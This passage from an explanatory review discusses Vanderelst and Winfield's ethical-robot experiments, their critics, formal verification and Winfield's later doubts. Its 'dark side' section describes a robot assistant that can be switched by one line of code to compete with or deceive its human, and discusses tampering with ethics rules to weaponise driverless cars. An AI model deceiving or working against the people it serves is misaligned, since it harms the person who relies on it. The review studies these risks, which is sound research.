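The experiments also provide little evidence about how the A-robot copes with wrong predictions, because the H-robot behaved as the A-robot's model assumed. Later experiments by Bremner and colleagues provide some evidence about errors in timing. Their robot misjudged how long its movements would take and reached the H-robot from the side, but it still blocked the H-robot because it revised its plan about once a second. They then added a rule favouring blocking points that the robot would reach early, and it intercepted the H-robot on its path.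 Frequent replanning can therefore make up for a bad estimate of walking time, but it would probably not be enough if a person stepped around the robot.

Real people also differ from the H-robot in what they know. Winfield writes that by default the A-robot treats a human as unaware of the danger. In some experiments, he and his colleagues let the A-robot call out "danger!" to the H-robot. If the H-robot answered that it understood, the A-robot reclassified it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it walk on. This addition is sensible because an engineer may have good reason to approach a dangerous machine, but a person who answers without thinking loses the robot's protection.

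Given that Vanderelst and Winfield offered simulation as an alternative to logic, the biggest gap in the experiments is that they do not compare the Ethical Layer with any other method. A few ordinary rules would have been enough for all four scenes: if the human is heading for the dangerous table, stand in the way; otherwise follow any order; otherwise stay away from the dangerous table. The experiments therefore can't show that simulation made the robot behave any better. To show that, the experimenters would have needed to test situations that the writers of the rules had not anticipated.

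The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* calls the robot's sense of ethics "extremely fragile", because a small change to the scoring code, even a typo, could reverse its priorities. It concludes that there is no alternative to expensive and careful experiments. If so, a change to the scoring code would require new trials, and five runs per scene would not be enough for a robot that works near people.

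Vanderelst and Winfield made a similarly limited claim in their companion paper on unethical robots. They wrote that such experiments show robots can behave ethically "at least in simple laboratory settings".

### From the laboratory to the world

In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield set two conditions for using the architecture outside the laboratory. Designers must be able to express the ethical behaviour they want as consequentialist rules, so that the robot can calculate how desirable an action is from its predicted outcome. The robot must also be able to predict outcomes accurately enough for the rules to work. They did not expect Asimov's laws to suit all, "if any", practical applications, and thought that each kind of job would need its own ethics.

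Vanderelst and Winfield tested the conditions on an example from Michael and Susan Anderson, a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot must either respect her decision or keep reminding her. The Andersons proposed that it should accept the refusal if the benefit of the medicine and the harm of missing it are both below a set threshold. This rule is already about consequences, so it easily meets the first condition. For the second, Vanderelst and Winfield suggested that a health worker could supply the expected benefit and harm, or that the robot could look them up in a database. They concluded that their architecture could handle at least one real ethical decision.

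It could, but the example makes little use of the architecture's distinctive features. A robot that gets its predictions from a nurse or a database does not need to simulate anything. In the preprint's terms, it predicts by association. Vanderelst and Winfield had also argued that the best applications involve people, because people vary too much for designers to program a response to every situation. The medication rule avoids most of that variety by representing the patient with two numbers.

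The example also had little practical testing. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, the Andersons built a related program that advised nurses on what to do when a patient refused treatment, but they never tried it with users in a real setting.

Vanderelst and Winfield tentatively suggested that researchers look for other small, self-contained ethical decisions and build robots to handle them. In a talk in June 2025, Winfield said there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and probably would not be any for some years.

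## How did other researchers, and the authors themselves, judge it?

Before anyone had built an Asimovian robot, Winfield guessed on Robohub that its ethics probably wouldn't satisfy a moral philosopher. But in 2015 he reported there that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper had read a paper by his team before the Nao article came out and concluded that they could call their robot ethical in a limited sense.

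She reasoned that any plausible moral theory has to give some weight to consequences, so a robot that weighs them attends to one kind of moral consideration. Its makers may claim that much, but not that it picks the right action all things considered. This is a low but reasonable standard. It suits the Nao's rescues better than its obedience, because the robot scores all orders alike, whether good or bad.

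Winfield called the robot an "ethical zombie". Hutt (2016) reports in *How to build an ethical robot* that he meant it behaves well because programmers made it do so, without any choice of its own. He still counted it as an explicit ethical agent in Moor's classification, since it predicts consequences and applies rules to them. But he treated the ability to justify a choice as a mark of full ethical agents, whereas Dennis and Fisher read Moor as expecting it of explicit agents too, a stricter standard that the Nao robot does not meet.

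### Moral, or merely safe?

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone should build such machines. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined the reasons researchers give for building machines that reason morally. They found all of them weak, and argued that nobody should develop such machines for sale until their supporters come up with better reasons.

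Of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objections to the reasons for building moral robots, the one about preventing harm bears most directly on this robot. Engineers have long made dangerous machines safer by limiting where people use them or by adding safety features, such as blade guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors. If researchers only want robots that prevent harm, van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue, they should call them safe robots, because the word "moral" encourages users to believe that the robot cares about them. This criticism seems to apply to the Nao, because its Ethical Layer scores a human's welfare only by their distance from a dangerous table.

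They also deny that robots in hospitals or armies will inevitably need moral reasoning. Their example is Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack. Lives depend on those calls, but a human operator makes the decisions.

Winfield answered in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint reply in which most of the authors speak for themselves. He argued that the bystander who stops someone from walking into a hole acts morally as well as safely, because the bystander means to help. He concedes that robots have no intentions, but says that their designers do and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' intentions. By that argument the lawn mower with a guard would be ethical too, since whoever put the guard on it also had good intentions.

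Susan and Michael Anderson, who also contributed to the reply, give a better answer. They say that acting ethically can mean doing some harm, as when a robot looking after a small boy rightly pushes him over to stop him running in front of a car. A lift door cannot make that kind of trade-off. Winfield's example of a robot that bumps into a person to keep them out of a hole does involve one, and the Nao sets aside an order for a while so that it can protect somebody. So "ethical" describes something in the design that "safe" does not, though it is a small thing.

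Another contributor, Fabio Fossa, imagines a gravely ill patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, but whose robot carer keeps feeding her without physically hurting her. The robot is safe, but it arguably wrongs her. Asimov's laws would make matters worse, because the First Law would require the robot to ignore her if she ordered it to stop.

On practical questions the two sides are closer than they sound. In Poulsen and colleagues, Winfield agrees that explicitly ethical robots are not inevitable, doubts that they would increase public trust, and is sceptical about using them in the real world. He calls the plea to halt commercial development premature, because such development hasn't started. If these robots ever became practical, he would want a public consultation first, and then tougher verification and closer regulation than ordinary robots get. He defends the research as science,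 an attempt to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour and what machinery that takes. The critics' case leaves this defence largely standing, because their main demand concerns products. (Other philosophers have since defended the responsible development of moral machines, and even their sale.)

### The return to logic

Engineers worried instead that successful trials can't show that a robot will always choose well. Dennis and colleagues took up this problem in 2015 with the e-pucks' consequence engine, replacing its weighted sum with a strict order of priority. From the available actions, the new engine selects those with the least severe predicted outcomes for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the least severe outcomes for the robot. No gain for the robot can therefore make up for harm to a human, whatever weights a programmer might have picked for the sum.

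Dennis and colleagues then applied model checking, in which a program tests whether a property holds in every state that a piece of software can reach. This requires a finite world, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. The grid had a hole in the middle, and the robot and two humans started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

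The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that the humans never fell, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. It did prove that a human did not fall if the robot had detected that the human was in danger and had a safe path to that human. In a further calculation, the first human never fell and the second fell 72% of the time. The robot always began by going to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which put the hole between it and the second human. We can infer little about real e-pucks from these figures, because real e-pucks could not cross the arena in a single step.

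A second proof, which didn't use the grid, is more useful. Dennis and colleagues gave the engine four unnamed actions. Each could result in any combination of the human ending up in the hole, the robot ending up in the hole, the human colliding with something and the robot colliding with something, which makes 65,536 cases. They proved that in every case the engine chose an action that left the human in the hole only if all the other actions did too, a result that no feasible number of robot trials could have established.

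However, the proof takes the engine's predictions as given, and they may be wrong. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it can choose an action that leaves only bad options for the next one. And Dennis and colleagues had to rewrite the engine in another programming language to check it, so they did not verify the code that had run on the e-pucks.

Bremner and colleagues, who included Winfield but not Vanderelst, combined the two lines of work on the Nao in 2019. If-then rules replaced the single score. They compare actions one law at a time, first by how far the human ends up from danger, then by how close the robot gets to the place it was ordered to go, and finally by how far the robot ends up from danger. Thresholds prevent trivial differences from determining the choice. In most of the trials, two actions that both kept the human at least 1.5 metres from danger counted as equally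 good under the First Law, so the choice between them depended on the next law.

They also added a planner and a recorder. When the controller has no safe proposal, the planner suggests three places to block the human's path: the earliest point the robot can reach in time, and two points further along. The recorder, modelled on aircraft flight recorders, logs the robots' positions, the options, the measurements for each option and the rule that decided between them. Investigators can use it to reconstruct why the robot left its route. This partly makes up for the explanation module that Vanderelst and Winfield never built, although the log would be more useful to an engineer than to a patient.

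Checking the new rules took a lot of computing. Bremner and colleagues wrote one property for each of Asimov's laws. The checker proved each property in under a minute when there were two actions to choose from, but with three, the researchers gave up after a week. They succeeded only after adding the assumption that if one action beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third. Even then, each proof took between 64 and 77 hours and covered 1.7 million states.

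The robot chose among five places in the rescue trials, but the team considered three enough for the proof. That seems fair, because a consistent ranking works the same way with any number of options. They called the result the first formally verified ethical robot, but noted that the scenario was a simple laboratory one. They also said that such a proof shows only that a robot acts for the right reasons, given what it knows, and that it may still do the wrong thing.

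All this undermines the contrast Vanderelst and Winfield drew between simulation and logic. A year after their article appeared in the journal, one of them was working on a robot that kept simulation for predicting outcomes but used logic to choose between them. Prediction and choice are separate jobs, and a robot can use a different method for each.

Bremner and colleagues removed the single overall score, but it may come back. They admit that their method for finding blocking points does not generalise well, and they suggest using machine learning to search for better plans. Such a search needs one overall number to maximise.

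### What the surveys say

Surveys have mostly described the robot, not always accurately. Dennis and Fisher, who both worked with Winfield, group it with the e-pucks as an "ethical consequence engine" and discuss it alongside Arkin's governor and the Andersons' learning system. Their main criticism is that simulation works for safety, because a robot can calculate where bodies will end up, but not for threats to a person's free will. It also probably won't predict how private information might travel between a patient's family and health workers.

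Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home. It might check that the owner knows the risks, and should then leave the owner alone. A model of moving bodies doesn't help with this, and a robot that took the First Law literally would confiscate the cigarettes. Dennis and Fisher therefore propose a central module that applies logical rules to evidence from several specialised modules, each dealing with one ethical concern. In such a design, Vanderelst and Winfield's simulator would handle safety.

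Bianco and Ognibene (2019), in *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics*, compared seven robot designs by how well they handle other agents' mental states. They credit this one with coping with false beliefs and with learning, but not with proactive behaviour. These ratings are nearly the reverse of what the robot does. The Nao assumes that the human does not know about the danger, and it never works out what the human believes. It learns nothing from one trial to the next. But it does abandon its own task to prevent an accident, which fits their definition of proactivity. They seem to have given credit for what simulation might allow in principle. For example, they justify the mark for learning by saying that a robot that simulates others can tell the behaviour of agents from the motion of objects.

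The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* gives the fullest description, but wrongly states that the consequence engine only ruled out actions. The Ethical Layer picks a place and sends the robot there, and without this ability the robot could not rescue anyone. The survey's warning about typos in the scoring code is much better founded, as Vanderelst and Winfield had already shown.

### The dark side

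In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield imagine a woman playing a shell game against a swindler, trying to guess which cup hides the ball. Her robot assistant, Walter, has X-ray vision and can point out the right cup. They staged this with two Nao robots, using two marked spots on the floor as response buttons. The robot playing the human walked to one of the buttons, but only the robot playing Walter knew which one was correct.

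About once a second, Walter evaluated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It predicted where both robots would end up, assuming the human would go wherever it pointed. Then it scored each robot's final position with the same safety formula as before, except the wrong button replaced the dangerous table. Vanderelst and Winfield ran three versions of the program, which differed in a single line.

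| Version | What the robot maximises | Human heads for the correct button | Human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and the human switches |
| Competitive | Its own score | Takes the correct button and blocks the human | Takes the correct button and lets the human lose |
| Aggressive | The human's score with a minus sign | Points to the wrong button, and the human switches | Does nothing |

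All three versions can use the same predictions because the predictions don't include a judgment about which outcome is better. Suppose the human is walking to the wrong button. Walter predicts that she will score about 0.08 if it does nothing and almost 1 if it points to the correct button. The ethical version chooses the action with the higher score, so it points. The aggressive version negates both scores, so doing nothing ranks higher. A robot needs to know where a person is going, what she stands to lose and how she will respond to advice, whether it is designed to help her or to cheat her.

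Vanderelst and Winfield admit that the result is "hardly surprising". The experiment also makes deception look easier than it is, because the H-robot trusted Walter completely, while a person would probably stop listening after losing once or twice. The worry behind the experiment is still serious, because giving robots a better understanding of people's weaknesses and wishes, so that they can help, also makes them more useful to anyone who wants to do harm.

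The 2018 version of the paper describes three ways this could happen. A dishonest manufacturer might build in behaviour that exploits its customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. Vanderelst and Winfield see no technical remedy for this, though compliance with ethical standards and the fear of exposure might help. A user or technician might change the robot's ethical settings, by mistake or on purpose, so they recommend that robots have no adjustable settings. In the preprint on the architecture, they had listed changeable rules as an advantage. They take the danger of hacking most seriously. An attacker who got into the ethics settings of a fleet of driverless cars could turn the cars into weapons.

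They argue that explicitly ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" to this because a small number of rules controls everything the robot does. They think an attacker would find it far harder to weaponise a car that has no such rules. They don't test this claim, and it is doubtful, because someone who can rewrite a car's ethical rules can perhaps rewrite its steering as well. Their point about the concentration of the rules is more convincing. The Ethical Layer is small and separate, which lets engineers verify it but also helps an attacker find the line to change.

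Encryption might protect the rules, or the robot could check them against a secure server before using them. In the 2016 preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield wanted a failed check to disable the whole robot. In the 2018 version, a failed check would disable only the ethics, leaving a robot that still worked but would not step in to save anyone. They did not expect either measure to stop a determined attacker, and in both versions they called for regulation and law.

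### From support to doubt

Between those two versions Winfield changed his mind about building ethical robots. In March 2016, Hutt reports, he was asking whether people who can build even minimally ethical robots are morally obliged to do so. That August, in a post about his shell-game experiment with Vanderelst, he wrote that people should build them, that the benefits would "far outweigh the risks", and that with driverless cars there might be no choice. He suggested that a secure server could issue each robot with a cryptographic ticket to switch on its ethics. In the preprint, Vanderelst and Winfield also described themselves as "advocating for ethical robots", but warned that engineering alone could not prevent misuse.

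The 2018 conference paper reports the same experiment but reaches the opposite conclusion. Vanderelst and Winfield wrote that, even with strong governance, the risk of tampering raised "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into real robots on which people's safety depends. Winfield acknowledged the reversal in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), writing that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks but was now "not so sure."

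No new experimental result explains the change in Winfield's view. He came to give more weight to hacking, which the preprint mentions only in passing. He also continued the research. The 2019 paper by Bremner and colleagues, which he co-wrote, opens by calling it imperative that autonomous robots can take human values into account. That seems at odds with the scepticism he expressed in Poulsen and colleagues the same year. The two are compatible if the laboratory work is meant to answer a scientific question, as he says it is, but someone who read only the Bremner paper would not guess that he had such doubts.

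Winfield put his doubts in the title of a June 2025 talk, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*. He said that the ethics of the people who make and use robots was a much more pressing concern than the ethics of the robots themselves, which was still basic research by a very small community. He also showed the film of the e-puck intercepting its companion at the edge of the hole, and said it was, to the best of his knowledge, the world's first demonstration of an explicitly ethical robot.
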